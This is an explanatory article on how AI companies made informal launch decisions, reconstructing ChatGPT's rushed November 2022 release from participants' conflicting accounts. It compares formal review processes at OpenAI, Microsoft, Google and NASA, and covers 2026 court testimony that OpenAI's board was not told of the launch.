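# Informal launch decisions at AI developers, from ChatGPT's research preview to rushed product releases

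## What a launch decision is and how one can be reconstructed

A launch decision is the choice to make an AI model, product or update available to people outside the company that built it. A few of these decisions since late 2022 have had very large effects. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft, its main partner, built a chatbot into the search engine Bing in February 2023, and Google opened a rival called Bard in March. According to later accounts, small groups made several of these decisions in days or weeks, with little or no review.

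In a formal review, named people judge a release against stated criteria before it may go ahead. A launch decision is informal when the people in charge make it without a required review, set criteria or a written record of their reasons, or when somebody shortens or overrules the review. An informal decision can still be careful and right, as when a small group argues hard about a release, but it leaves outsiders little evidence of how it was made.

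### What a company settles at a launch

A launch decision covers which model is released, in which product, to whom, on what date and with what safeguards, and who has the power to withdraw it. It can also be a decision not to release. Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* that OpenAI called off a release in September 2026 because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization. The date and audience can matter as much as whether to release at all. The US government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Microsoft had earlier voluntarily restricted which customers could use Custom Neural Voice, a product that makes synthetic voices almost identical to real ones,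 after an internal review (Microsoft, 2022).

Whether a developer can withdraw a system depends on how the system reaches its users. In a paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) said that it offers its most powerful models only as services and shares their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only with Microsoft. It can therefore change or switch off such a model for everyone at once. A developer that publishes the weights cannot do this, because other people already have copies on their own machines.

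When people speak of launching "an AI", they often mean launching a model, a product or an update. A model is the trained system. A product is what people use, which includes the model, an interface, hidden instructions, content filters and rules about who may have access. An update is a change to a product people already use, or to the model inside it. Several products can use the same model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in 2023 that the models behind ChatGPT were available free, by paid subscription and through an API, a connection that lets other companies build on them. *Testimony of Sam Altman Before the US Senate* also dates ChatGPT to November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 to March 2023.

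The distinction matters because companies differ in what they review. A company that reviews only new models may release a new product built on an old model without review, and one that reviews only new products may do the same with an update.

### The reviews that existed on paper at the end of 2022

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Microsoft (2023), in its own paper for the UK summit, dated the board's procedures to 2021 and described how they worked. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and any model above a threshold had to go before the board ahead of its first release. For each case, staff documented how they had looked for risks, measured them and tried to reduce them, with adversarial tests and outside evaluators where appropriate. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the model within a Microsoft product. OpenAI's paper adds that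 the board ruled only on deployment, not on whether to train a model.

The two papers differ on which models the board had reviewed by October 2023. OpenAI called GPT-4 "the first eligible deployment," while Microsoft wrote of "several frontier models, including GPT-4." Both can be true if the others came after GPT-4. If GPT-4 was the first model to qualify, the board had no duty to review ChatGPT, the first case in this history, which OpenAI released on an older and weaker model. OpenAI did not publish the threshold for review, and some models above it may not have been reviewed. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that lawyers had cleared one model to skip the company's safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

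Microsoft also had rules for all its AI systems, the most detailed of the period. Its Responsible AI Standard, published in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022), required a team to write an impact assessment early on and get named reviewers to approve it before development started. The team had to define release criteria, test the system against them and record the results. It also needed a rollback plan stating how long it would take to withdraw the whole system or turn off a single feature. Teams had to report any system that met the definition of a "sensitive use" to a central Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes one such case, a request involving face recognition. An employee entered it in an intake tool, and a designated "Responsible AI Champ" gathered the facts and looked for precedents. Harder cases went to a working group of Aether, the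 company's advisory committee on AI ethics.

This process was close to a full formal review, with two weaknesses. Product teams wrote many of the release criteria themselves, and a team that missed certain criteria could still proceed if it consulted its reviewers and documented a plan for managing the gap until it could close it. The requirements for updates were also looser. A team had to reopen the impact assessment once a year, when it added a new intended use, and before it moved to a new release stage. A change in a chatbot's behavior that affected neither its intended uses nor its release stage could wait for the annual reassessment, although the team was still supposed to repeat its routine evaluations.

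Google judged projects against its AI Principles, published in 2018, which list seven aims and four prohibited kinds of application. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* describes three steps. At intake, any team may ask for advice, and reviewers also look through incoming research papers and product ideas. In the analysis, they weigh benefits and harms, consult specialists in privacy, security or fairness, and apply precedents. Then they decide whether Google should pursue the application. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) adds that reviewers treated risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency, and also considered the harm of not launching. They could approve a project, approve it with recommendations, or call for a more thorough rework. They conducted hundreds of reviews that year and cleared most projects on condition that the team adopted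 their suggestions.

The review could block a release. Google held back a general-purpose facial recognition service within months of adopting the principles, as it reported at the time. In 2022 it held back Imagen, a text-to-image model. Reviewers saw that unrestricted images of people could lead to deepfakes and harmful stereotypes, so Google at first blocked such images even in internal tests. Employees complained, partly because competitors' models could draw people. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces to check whether an existing classifier could catch the photorealistic ones. It could, so they loosened the rule to allow people without realistic faces. Google still declined to release the model, because early assessments showed a bias toward lighter skin and, in pictures of professions, toward Western gender stereotypes. Fourteen months after that report, one of Google's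 worst launches went wrong because of images of people.

It is less clear whether the review covered every project, since it depended heavily on teams coming forward. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) quotes the view of Blake Lemoine, then a Google engineer, that teams such as YouTube did seek out ethics reviews but were the exception. That is one employee's impression, and Google's figure of hundreds of reviews doesn't settle the matter because Google didn't give the number of projects that went unreviewed. Google was also vague about the reviewers' authority. In the one-page outline they decide, but in the progress report they "provide launch guidance," which an executive can set aside, as the case of Bard would show.

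These procedures have since changed. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has a section on the deployment decision, and legislators have also imposed duties on developers.

### Previews and experiments

OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview," Microsoft opened the new Bing as a "limited preview," and Google called Bard an "experiment." None of the written rules were looser for products with such labels. Microsoft's standard treated a preview as a release stage and required another review of the impact assessment before the product moved to the next stage. Google's AI Test Kitchen, where outsiders could try experimental applications of its language model LaMDA online, was a modest trial, but it went through multiple reviews. LaMDA itself had been through eleven reviews by the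 end of 2022. The DSB judged products by their capability, whatever they were called.

The labels changed expectations. A preview warns users that the system will make mistakes, and it gives the company a reason to do less before release, because the trial is supposed to be the test. OpenAI made this a policy, called iterative deployment, of releasing early and in steps and learning from how people use the system. There is a serious argument for this policy. OpenAI pointed out that even after extensive testing a company cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system, and no developer has shown otherwise.

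The argument holds for a small trial that somebody is watching and can stop. But a company can call a release of any size a "preview". Microsoft admitted people to the new Bing from a waiting list, while anyone who could open an account in a supported country could use ChatGPT from the first day. A label that suits a few thousand testers can end up on a product used worldwide, and the review done for a small trial does not expand to match.

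### A yardstick from spaceflight

NASA's flight readiness review is an example of a fully formal launch decision. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, or Rogers Commission, described it in 1986. Contractors certified their parts of the shuttle in writing at Level IV, project managers reviewed them at Level III and the program manager at Level II, and an associate administrator of NASA chaired the final conference at Level I. Officials signed by name and recorded known dangers as launch constraints, which could be lifted only by a recorded waiver. NASA followed this procedure before the launch of January 28, 1986, in which seven astronauts died. The procedure did not prevent the accident, but it allowed the commission to trace how NASA came to approve the launch. The commission found that a constraint concerning the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster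 rockets, had been waived six consecutive times, and that officials at Levels I and II had not known about the constraint or the waivers. It also found that engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had advised the night before against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, that their managers reversed the advice after a half-hour private discussion, and that a Level III manager, Stanley Reinartz, chose not to report the matter to higher levels. When another manager, Lawrence Mulloy, testified that the readiness record showed everyone had known of the O-ring problem, the commission checked the record, which was several inches thick, and found no mention of it.

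The comparison shows what people can learn afterwards from a record, including that the paperwork failed, but it does not show that paperwork makes launches safe. It is reasonable to require less certainty before launching a chatbot than a shuttle, because a company can usually withdraw a chatbot within hours or days, whereas nobody can call a shuttle back after ignition. How much less depends on the harm users could cause or suffer before the chatbot is withdrawn.

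### Five questions and seven kinds of evidence

The Challenger inquiry suggests asking, in every case, who decided, on what basis, who objected, who was told, and what was recorded. The person who announces a release is often not the one who could have stopped it. The basis may be a test result or a rival's launch date. The most important thing about an objection is how far up it went, since the Thiokol engineers objected clearly and at length but the officials at the top never heard them. People who were told may have been consulted beforehand or may have only read about the decision afterwards. A document written when the decision was made is worth more than any later account, because its writer did not yet know how things would turn out.

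For AI launches such records are mostly missing or private, so the cases rest on other kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness.

Interviews record the memories of people who were present, but those people already know the outcome, and they can easily remember a famous success as a better or stranger decision than it was. Witnesses under oath can be punished for lying, but they can still misremember honestly. Two NASA managers who had taken part in the same telephone conference contradicted each other before the Rogers Commission about whether Thiokol had recommended a delay. Public traces, such as archived web pages and users' posts, show what people received and when, but almost nothing about the reasons. Leaked documents date from the time of the decision, but the leaker chose which ones to release, and a reply that would change their meaning may be missing. Employees can describe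 pressure that would never appear in an official document, though many speak anonymously or after a falling-out, and few saw the whole decision. A company's own post-mortem, an account of a failure written after it, draws on data that nobody else has, but its writers have customers, regulators and possible lawsuits in mind. Comparison with releases that companies tested for longer can prove that delay was possible, but not that it would have prevented the harm.

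The table gives the six main cases in order of date, with the evidence that carries most weight in each.

| Date of release | Release | Company | What was new | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | A product on an existing family of models | Recollections of the people who launched it |
| February 7, 2023 | Bing Chat | Microsoft | A product on GPT-4, a model not yet public | Public traces |
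| March 21, 2023 | Bard | Google | A product on a version of LaMDA | Leaked documents |
| February 2024 | Image generation in Gemini, the renamed Bard | Google | A feature in an existing product | Official apologies and leaked documents |
| May 13, 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | A model, placed in ChatGPT and the API | Employees' accounts and lawsuits |
| April 25, 2025 | Update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI | An update to a model already in use | The company's post-mortem |

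## ChatGPT as the people who launched it remember it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, with a blog post and a short Twitter thread by Altman. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from interviews the participants gave, some within two months of the launch and some more than three years after it. The participants agree that the model was old, that the final push took about two weeks, and that hardly anyone expected a hit. They disagree about who made the decision and why.

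### A chatbot on the shelf

Accounts differ on when ChatGPT began. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), which draws on interviews with four members of the team, begins in December 2021 with WebGPT, a tool that searched the web and wrote answers to questions. The team liked its conversational form and put a similar interface on GPT-3.5, a successor to OpenAI's 2020 text model GPT-3. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, put the start in early 2022, when OpenAI was struggling to get GPT-3 to produce what users wanted. One team thought a chatbot would help, because people's replies would keep showing where the model had gone wrong. In an interview with the investment firm a16z, Murati traced ChatGPT to OpenAI's work, more than five years earlier, on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the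 model toward the ones they prefer.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's cofounder and president, told Kahn that people testing early versions of the chatbot were unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI turned to expert chatbots for particular professions but found that it lacked the data to train them. *Forbes* reported in February 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2025) that Altman and his colleagues had shelved the general chatbot in the fall of 2022. They returned to it in November, after the specialized versions failed to catch on inside the company.

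Nick Turley, the product manager who later became head of ChatGPT, gave his fullest account in *Nick Turley*, an August 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast. Around the time GPT-4 finished training, he said, OpenAI wanted something that ordinary people could use directly. Its existing business sold model access to developers, but every change to a model broke the developers' apps, and users' complaints reached OpenAI only through the developers. A group of volunteers held a hackathon on GPT-4, where one prototype joined meetings and another wrote code. The group included someone from the supercomputing team who had once built an iPhone app and a researcher who had written a little server code. They worked on these tools for a couple of months, but testers kept trying to use each one for other things, so the group decided to ship something open-ended.

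Brockman and Turley agree that the specialized tools failed, but they give nearly opposite reasons. Brockman says OpenAI could not build them well enough and fell back on the general chatbot almost as a "Hail Mary." Turley says users had already shown that they wanted the general one. The launch was closer to a gamble in Brockman's version than in Turley's, where it had some evidence behind it. Brockman spoke less than two months after the launch and Turley almost three years after it. Turley also mentioned that he likes to tell the story at OpenAI's hackathons to encourage people to ship their ideas, and the retelling may have made it neater.

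The trial produced little evidence. According to The Verge, the team shared the prototype with about 50 friends and family members, and Turley emailed each one every day. Liam Fedus, a researcher on the project, recalled that about 10 percent used it daily, which would be five people. Two of them, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The Verge reported that the team later saw these figures as a sign of staying power. Yet Fedus had said in March 2023 that the private test gave the team confidence before the launch. He may have felt that confidence at the time, or ChatGPT's success may have led him to remember it as stronger than it was.

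### Two weeks in November

Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* wrote the most detailed early account, a column of February 3, 2023, which Picciano (2023) reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* In mid-November, Roose reported, an executive told staff that OpenAI would release a free public chatbot in two weeks. The news confused some of them because they had spent the year on GPT-4, which OpenAI planned to release in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. Roose relied on three unnamed people with knowledge of the company's workings and did not name the executive. OpenAI declined to comment.

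Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told CNBC that some weeks before the launch, the executive team spent a whole meeting debating whether to release ChatGPT. According to OODA Loop's summary of the interview, some of those present doubted that it was right or worth the company's time. OpenAI had a limited number of the chips that run such models, and it saw itself as a maker of tools for developers and businesses. Altman was in favor of "just trying it." The Verge reported that other members of the team wanted to wait for GPT-4, or at least for something more polished, because rivals' half-finished bots had failed in public. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, an AI system for scientific text, after three days.

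The accounts differ slightly on when the decision was made. Roose counted thirteen days from the decision to the launch, which puts the decision on November 17. The Verge put the final call two weeks before the end of the month, and Turley says ten days. Turley may have been speaking loosely, or he may have been counting working days. There are exactly ten weekdays from Thursday, November 17 to Wednesday, November 30, including Thanksgiving, and the team canceled its Thanksgiving plans. He did not mean that the whole project took ten days, although Rachitsky, in *Inside ChatGPT*, his notes on their interview, credits Turley's hackathon team with having "shipped ChatGPT in just 10 days." When Rachitsky suggested something similar in conversation, Turley corrected him. The hackathon had come much earlier, and the research on chat had been going on for far longer.

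By mid-November most of the system existed, according to Christina Kim, a researcher on the team, but nobody had tested its security weaknesses. The team therefore spent much of the sprint on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users intend, said that everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model, some outside groups did the same, and trusted users with early access sent in comments (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*). Brockman gave a longer timetable at a conference in March 2023, saying that OpenAI had put the chatbot through internal tests and months of beta testing to avoid a repeat of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that turned racist in 2016 (Yao, 2023, *The Story Behind ChatGPT*). Both accounts can be true, because people can use a chatbot for months without trying to make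 it write malware. The attacks seem to have come mainly in the last two weeks before launch.

The team also set a standard for release by comparing ChatGPT with models already on the market. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led the work, told Heaven that the main worry was that the model made things up. Other models with the same fault were already public, including OpenAI's own InstructGPT, so ChatGPT would be "good to go" if it beat them on factuality and other safety questions. The team's "limited evaluations" found it somewhat more factual and safer, and they went ahead. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that the tests turned up unwanted outputs, but only of kinds also produced by GPT-3.5, which developers had been using for months.

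This is a sensible criterion as far as it goes, but Schulman did not say how many questions the evaluations contained or by what margin ChatGPT won. The larger weakness is that he compared two models, although what was new was the product. OpenAI had offered GPT-3.5 to developers, most of whom were building something and knew roughly what they were dealing with. ChatGPT was free, needed no technical skill, and was open to students with essays to write. A fault that matters little among thousands of developers can matter a great deal among millions of people, even if the model makes it no more often. Agarwal made much the same point three months after the launch, when she told Heaven that ChatGPT's popularity had made problems the team already knew about critical.

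OpenAI also restricted ChatGPT less than its previous consumer hit, the image generator DALL-E 2. When it released DALL-E 2 earlier in 2022, it blocked words and phrases connected with violence and nudity. According to Roose, several executives, including Altman, thought those restrictions were heavy-handed, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT more freedom to talk about politics, sex and religion.

The team made some choices because of the schedule. Turley said they refused to expand the project and left out the list of past conversations, although they expected people to want it. It was the first thing users asked for. They wondered whether two more weeks of training would improve the model, but decided not to wait because the holidays were approaching. One colleague recalled that anything that missed a certain point in November would not come out until February.

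### The night before

On the eve of the launch, staff were still calling the product "Chat with GPT-3.5." Turley said the team shortened the name the night before, or possibly during the day, and described the period as a blur. He told Lenny's Podcast that they had wanted a dull technical name because they regarded ChatGPT as "a research demo, not a product."

The best-known story about the launch also comes from that evening. Mark Chen told it in July 2025 on OpenAI's own podcast (OpenAI, 2025). He was chief research officer by then, but in 2022 he was a member of technical staff. He recalled that Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, tried the model on ten hard questions and got acceptable answers to "maybe only" five. After that, Chen said, there was "a real decision the night before" about whether to launch.

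Neither Chen nor Turley, who sat beside him, explained how OpenAI resolved the doubt. Chen drew the lesson that people who build models get used to them so quickly that they can no longer see what would impress a newcomer. Turley added that the episode was a reminder of how often everyone is wrong about AI. OpenAI launched the next day, so the doubters either changed their minds or lost the argument. But Chen didn't say who made the final choice, what argument settled the matter, or whether five out of ten counted as a failure. It isn't clear whether Sutskever opposed the launch or merely thought the chatbot unimpressive.

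Independent accounts support the second reading. Best of AI's *OpenAI cofounder surprised by ChatGPT's massive success* (2023), a summary of a Business Insider article, reports that Sutskever admitted underrating ChatGPT because it could not answer questions accurately. Murati told a16z that the worry a week before the launch was that it "wasn't good enough." So the mood Chen describes is credible, and it had lasted at least several days. The details are less certain. Chen called the story "very famous" inside OpenAI, and numbers tend to get rounded when people retell a story for years.

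These doubts were all about quality and demand. In the Anchorage Daily News' *The man who unleashed AI on an unsuspecting Silicon Valley* (2023), Altman recalled that the employees questioned whether the model was good enough, whether people would use it, and whether anybody wanted to chat. None of the participants describes anyone trying to stop the launch that night because people might misuse the chatbot.

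### A "low-key research preview"

The team held its launch meeting in a small room, and Fedus remembered thinking, "I guess it's out there now." In a thread that Willison reproduced on the third anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, Altman called it "an early demo" with many limitations and "very much a research release." People inside the company described it as a "low-key research preview." Andrew Mayne, who worked at OpenAI in 2022 and hosted its podcast, remembered a meeting about the phrase and said that they meant it, because the underlying model had been out for months.

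Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that many employees who had no direct part in the launch, "including those in safety functions," did not realize it had happened. Willison (2023) quotes the passage, and Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI* says the article was based on interviews with ten current and former employees. Hao and Warzel's report seems to conflict with Leike's statement that everybody at OpenAI had tried to break the model. Leike may have meant everybody who was involved, or people may have tested a chatbot without knowing when it would be released. Some safety staff, including Leike and Agarwal, took part in the preparations. But OpenAI had only about 375 employees, by Altman's count in early 2023, and it is odd for a company of that size to open a product to the public without telling the people who might have to deal with its misuse.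 Some of the company's directors did not know about the launch either.

One employee told Hao and Warzel about a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. Brockman announced that it had reached a million users within five days. In The Verge's version, employees answered a poll on Slack. Most guessed between 10,000 and 50,000, and when somebody suggested a million, others called it wildly optimistic. There may have been both a bet and a poll, or one event that two people remember differently. In both versions, nearly everyone was wrong by a factor of ten or more. Altman described his own error similarly in January 2023, telling an audience that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything."

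The low forecast left the company unprepared for demand. Users in Japan overwhelmed the servers within hours of the launch, while the researchers slept. Turley recalled thinking on the first day that the dashboard must be broken, on the second that Japanese Reddit users had found the site, and on the third that the excitement would die off. By the fourth he thought ChatGPT would change the world. The company ran out of graphics chips and database connections, and showed visitors who could not get in a humorous poem.

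Turley has also said that OpenAI did not intend to keep ChatGPT running. He told Lenny's Podcast that the plan was to ship before the holidays, come back, collect the data "and then wind it down." In BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), an interview on an investors' podcast, he said that it was free because it was a demo, and that the team meant to close it after a month. Paid subscriptions came later, as a way to turn away less serious users when capacity was short.

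If there was a plan to close ChatGPT after a month, the light review is easier to defend, because a month's demonstration needs less scrutiny than a permanent service. Evidence from the time only partly supports such a plan. In his launch thread, Altman called ChatGPT a demo but gave no end date. In The Verge's December 2024 account, Turley remembered wanting to release it and look at the lessons after the holiday, but The Verge reported nothing about closing it. The plan may well have been an assumption among a few people who never had to act on it.

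### Ten accounts of one decision

The table sets the accounts out in rough order of date.

| Account | Who decided or pushed for it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn, January 2023, from Brockman | The company; Brockman had doubts | Testers were lukewarm, expert chatbots had failed, and this was a last attempt |
| Roose's column, February 2023, from unnamed insiders | Top executives | Rivals might release chatbots first; feedback would improve GPT-4 |
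| *Forbes*, February 2023, as Willison quotes it | Altman and colleagues | Specialized versions had not caught on; tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had stirred up the field |
| Heaven, March 2023, from Schulman and others | The team, as "we" | The model did better than public ones in limited tests |
| Anchorage Daily News, April 2023, from Altman | Altman, against other people's wishes | He thought it worth doing |
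| a16z, undated, from Murati | The company, as "we" | Researchers' feedback would make GPT-4 safer |
| OODA Loop, undated, from Lightcap | The executive team, with Altman in favor | "Just trying it" |
| The Verge, December 2024, from Fedus and Kim | Schulman, alongside Altman | People should get AI into their hands quickly |
| OpenAI's podcast, July 2025, from Chen and Turley | Nobody named | Feedback from the outside world; the holidays |
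| Lenny's Podcast, August 2025, from Turley | A volunteer team, with Turley setting the pace | To learn what people would use it for |

The sharpest conflict is between Altman and two of his researchers, Fedus and Kim. Altman said that OpenAI usually decides by consensus and that the launch was a rare "contentious unilateral decision" of his own. Fedus and Kim said that Schulman had the deciding vote and pushed for an early release together with Altman, which would mean that Altman did not decide alone. They had little reason to flatter Schulman, who had left for a competitor by the time they spoke. Altman's claim appeared in print a little over four months after the launch, when he had something to gain from taking credit for it.

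Still, each of them may be describing a different moment. The executives argued over whether to release a chatbot at all, and Altman's support would have counted most there. Somebody then had to choose a date and a version, which sounds more like Schulman, who had also argued for a general chatbot over a tool for meetings or coding. Turley drove the schedule. OpenAI could still have called off the launch on the last night, and Chen remembers that as the real decision. This reconstruction fits most of the evidence, but it is an inference, and it does not identify Roose's unnamed executive.

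Roose's column, citing anonymous sources, gives fear of competitors as a motive, and *Forbes* hinted at it. The insiders who spoke openly mention users' feedback, the old model, the holidays or their wish to put AI in people's hands. The fear of competitors may still have been real, since employees have good reason not to tell a reporter on the record that their company hurried a release to beat a rival, and Roose's informants spoke earlier than most. The fear was also reasonable, because Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, did have an unreleased chatbot. Kahn raised the possibility that the launch was tied to the large sum OpenAI was raising from investors at the time. OpenAI told him that the timing was a coincidence, and none of the other accounts supports the suspicion.

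An executive could worry about competitors, want data for GPT-4 and think the risk small because the model was old, all at the same time. It is uncertain which of these reasons set the date. Feedback for GPT-4 would have been nearly as useful in January, and only competitors or the holidays explain a launch at the end of November.

### Releasing early in order to learn

The people who launched ChatGPT defend the decision by citing OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment. Leike gave the most careful version of this defense, telling Heaven that OpenAI puts its effort into watching how people use a system and reacting, but that a company must still deal in advance with the problems it can foresee. Chen and Turley went further in 2025. Chen said that every delay means losing feedback, that deliberating "in a vacuum" is no substitute for it, and that if a company has to revert something, "that's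 fine." Turley compared the old way of releasing models to making hardware, which has to be right the first time. He said ChatGPT was the beginning of something more like software, which a company updates often and pulls back when it fails, so less depends on each release.

In November 2022 OpenAI worried about whether anyone wanted a chatbot, and events have proved the policy right on that question. Feedback from fifty friends and family members had been misleading, and so had the answers to Sutskever's ten questions. More internal debate would probably not have produced a better answer.

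Agarwal said that in the weeks after the launch, the team went through the worst examples people had found and added jailbreaks, or tricks for getting around a chatbot's restrictions, to the data for training and testing. Brockman said in March 2023 that OpenAI had released four or five versions since December, that they were more accurate, and that older jailbreaks had stopped working. But that same month, Agarwal called it "quite easy" to write prompts that got past the refusals.

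However, the argument depends on being able to go back, and it is weaker for effects further from the model. Correcting the model does not change the answers people have already received, which in Heaven's examples included malware for stealing credit card numbers. It also does not help the schools, including New York City's, that banned ChatGPT within about two months of its launch because of homework.

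OpenAI could have switched ChatGPT off at any time, but it never did. By Turley's account, the demo stopped being optional within weeks. Once people loved it, even an outage "didn't feel super good," and after the holidays the team began making the service permanent. By early February OpenAI had announced a $20-a-month subscription. Success makes a product harder to switch off, and it also exposes more people to any fault.

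OpenAI could not control how its rivals reacted. Roose reported that Google declared a "code red" and sped up many of its AI products, that Microsoft planned to put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, and that the Chinese company Baidu was preparing a similar chatbot for March. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* adds that Google scrambled to release Bard and that other Chinese companies joined the rush. Even if OpenAI had closed the site in January as planned, its competitors would still have known that a very large number of people wanted a chatbot.

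It is debatable how much of this OpenAI caused. Before ChatGPT launched, Microsoft had already invested $3 billion in the company, and OpenAI was seeking more. If the executives were right to fear that a competitor would launch first, much of the race would have started anyway, perhaps a few months later. But excusing the launch's effect on rivals by appealing to a race is hard to reconcile with the participants' main defense, that the launch was a small experiment done to learn something.

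OpenAI also didn't have to open ChatGPT to everybody. Murati said that the original intention was to get feedback from researchers to help with GPT-4, which the company planned to spend six months making safer. Thousands of researchers on a waiting list would have provided that feedback. OpenAI had used a waiting list for DALL-E 2 that same year, and Turley first contacted a friend at the company to get off it. Rachitsky lists the absence of one for ChatGPT among the "accidental decisions" of the launch. A waiting list would not have fooled competitors for long, but it would have let the company anticipate demand and admit people at a rate it could handle. Instead, OpenAI went in one step from about fifty invited users to anyone with an account. Defenders can point out that OpenAI had released the model in steps, by giving developers access to GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but it had not put either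 version in front of the general public.

Turley has since told Lenny's Podcast that ordinary product work should move as fast as possible, but that a frontier model needs a rigorous process with red teaming, outside advice and a system card, a published report on the model's tests and risks. By that rule, ChatGPT could move fast in 2022 because it was an interface on an existing model. Yet in the same interview he said ChatGPT had taught the company that there is no distinction between model and product: "The model is the product." If so, a product launch should not skip the rigorous process just because the model is old.

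### How far to trust the memories

In hindsight, people like to recall the doubts that ChatGPT's success refuted. The chief scientist was unimpressed, colleagues laughed at a guess of a million users, and the president thought ChatGPT might flop. These memories make the company look modest and the early release look wise. If ChatGPT had failed as Galactica did, the same people would probably remember the same two weeks as reckless, and the five poor answers as a warning that somebody ignored. A worry about misuse would not fit the story so well, because reaching a million users did not resolve it.

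Interviews hosted by OpenAI also leave gaps in the account. On the company's podcast, Mayne asked whether everybody had thought ChatGPT was ready, and Chen replied with the story of Sutskever's test. Mayne, who had been there himself, added his own memories but did not ask who had overruled the doubters or whether they had discussed safety. From the start, OpenAI had been careful about what the public heard. According to two people who saw the exchange, Altman asked Brockman in December 2022 to delete a tweet about reaching two million users because he thought it unwise to advertise such rapid growth.

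Some admissions are more believable because they don't flatter the speaker. Brockman said he had doubted the product he was running the company to build, Schulman called his evaluations limited, and Kim said security weaknesses were untested two weeks before release. Roose's anonymous sources, Turley and the researchers who spoke to The Verge had no reason to coordinate, yet all describe a decision in mid-November, an old model and a sprint of about two weeks. Their agreement is enough to establish that OpenAI launched ChatGPT in a hurry.

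The speakers' accounts don't settle who decided to launch ChatGPT, or why. Most of the speakers say "we," and the exceptions contradict each other. None of them supports their version with a memo, minutes or a test report from November 2022. Such documents may exist, and the Slack messages very likely do. Until OpenAI or a court releases them, the stories that Altman decided alone and that Schulman cast the deciding vote are evidence of the two men's reputations as much as of what happened.

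## OpenAI's board and safety board in sworn testimony

In the spring of 2026, several people who had run or overseen OpenAI testified about its launches in a lawsuit Elon Musk had brought against the company. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its first years. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he accused Altman and Brockman of secretly turning it toward profit. The trial opened in federal court in Oakland, California, at the end of April and lasted about three weeks.

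### How a suit about a charity came to cover launches

Musk's complaint was about OpenAI's legal structure, and launches became relevant because of the board's role. A nonprofit board controlled the whole organization, including the business that sold its products. In November 2023 that board fired Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid" with its members, and he returned within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to quit. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that executives had kept important decisions from the people meant to supervise them. A magistrate judge ruled that the firing was relevant. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of Sutskever's sworn pretrial questioning on October 1, 2025, shows the lawyers disputing how far that ruling went.

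*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) picks out the most telling parts of the thousands of pages of evidence that became public in January 2026. One is from the deposition of Tasha McCauley, a tech entrepreneur who sat on the board from 2018 until Altman's return. A lawyer listed six incidents and asked her whether each had contributed to Altman's firing, and she agreed that all six had. Two were about who should sit on the board, and the other four were about releases: Altman's failure to tell the board about ChatGPT in advance, his statement about safety approval for three additions to GPT-4, a test of GPT-4 in India that the Deployment Safety Board had not reviewed, and his statement that lawyers had exempted a model called GPT-4 Turbo from that board's review.

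The jurors watched recorded depositions by McCauley, Murati and Helen Toner, another director who had voted to fire Altman. Altman, Sutskever and Shivon Zilis, a former director close to Musk, also testified during the trial.

The verdict did not settle the testimony about launches. On May 18 nine jurors, acting as advisers to the judge, took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust. OpenAI argued that the time had run out because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and it set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's large investment in 2023.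 The jurors therefore had to decide when the three years began, and the title of Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* indicates that they did not go beyond that question. Musk vowed to appeal. The testimony against Altman led to no finding on whether he misled his board.

### The directors and ChatGPT

Toner said in her deposition that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge's running courtroom report, she was not surprised that nobody had told her, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things." She concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role." She had said much the same publicly on a podcast in May 2024.

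McCauley confirmed that Altman's silence about ChatGPT was one reason for his firing. Zilis testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the launch happening "without any semblance of board communication," and that this was the first worry about Altman she had raised inside the company.

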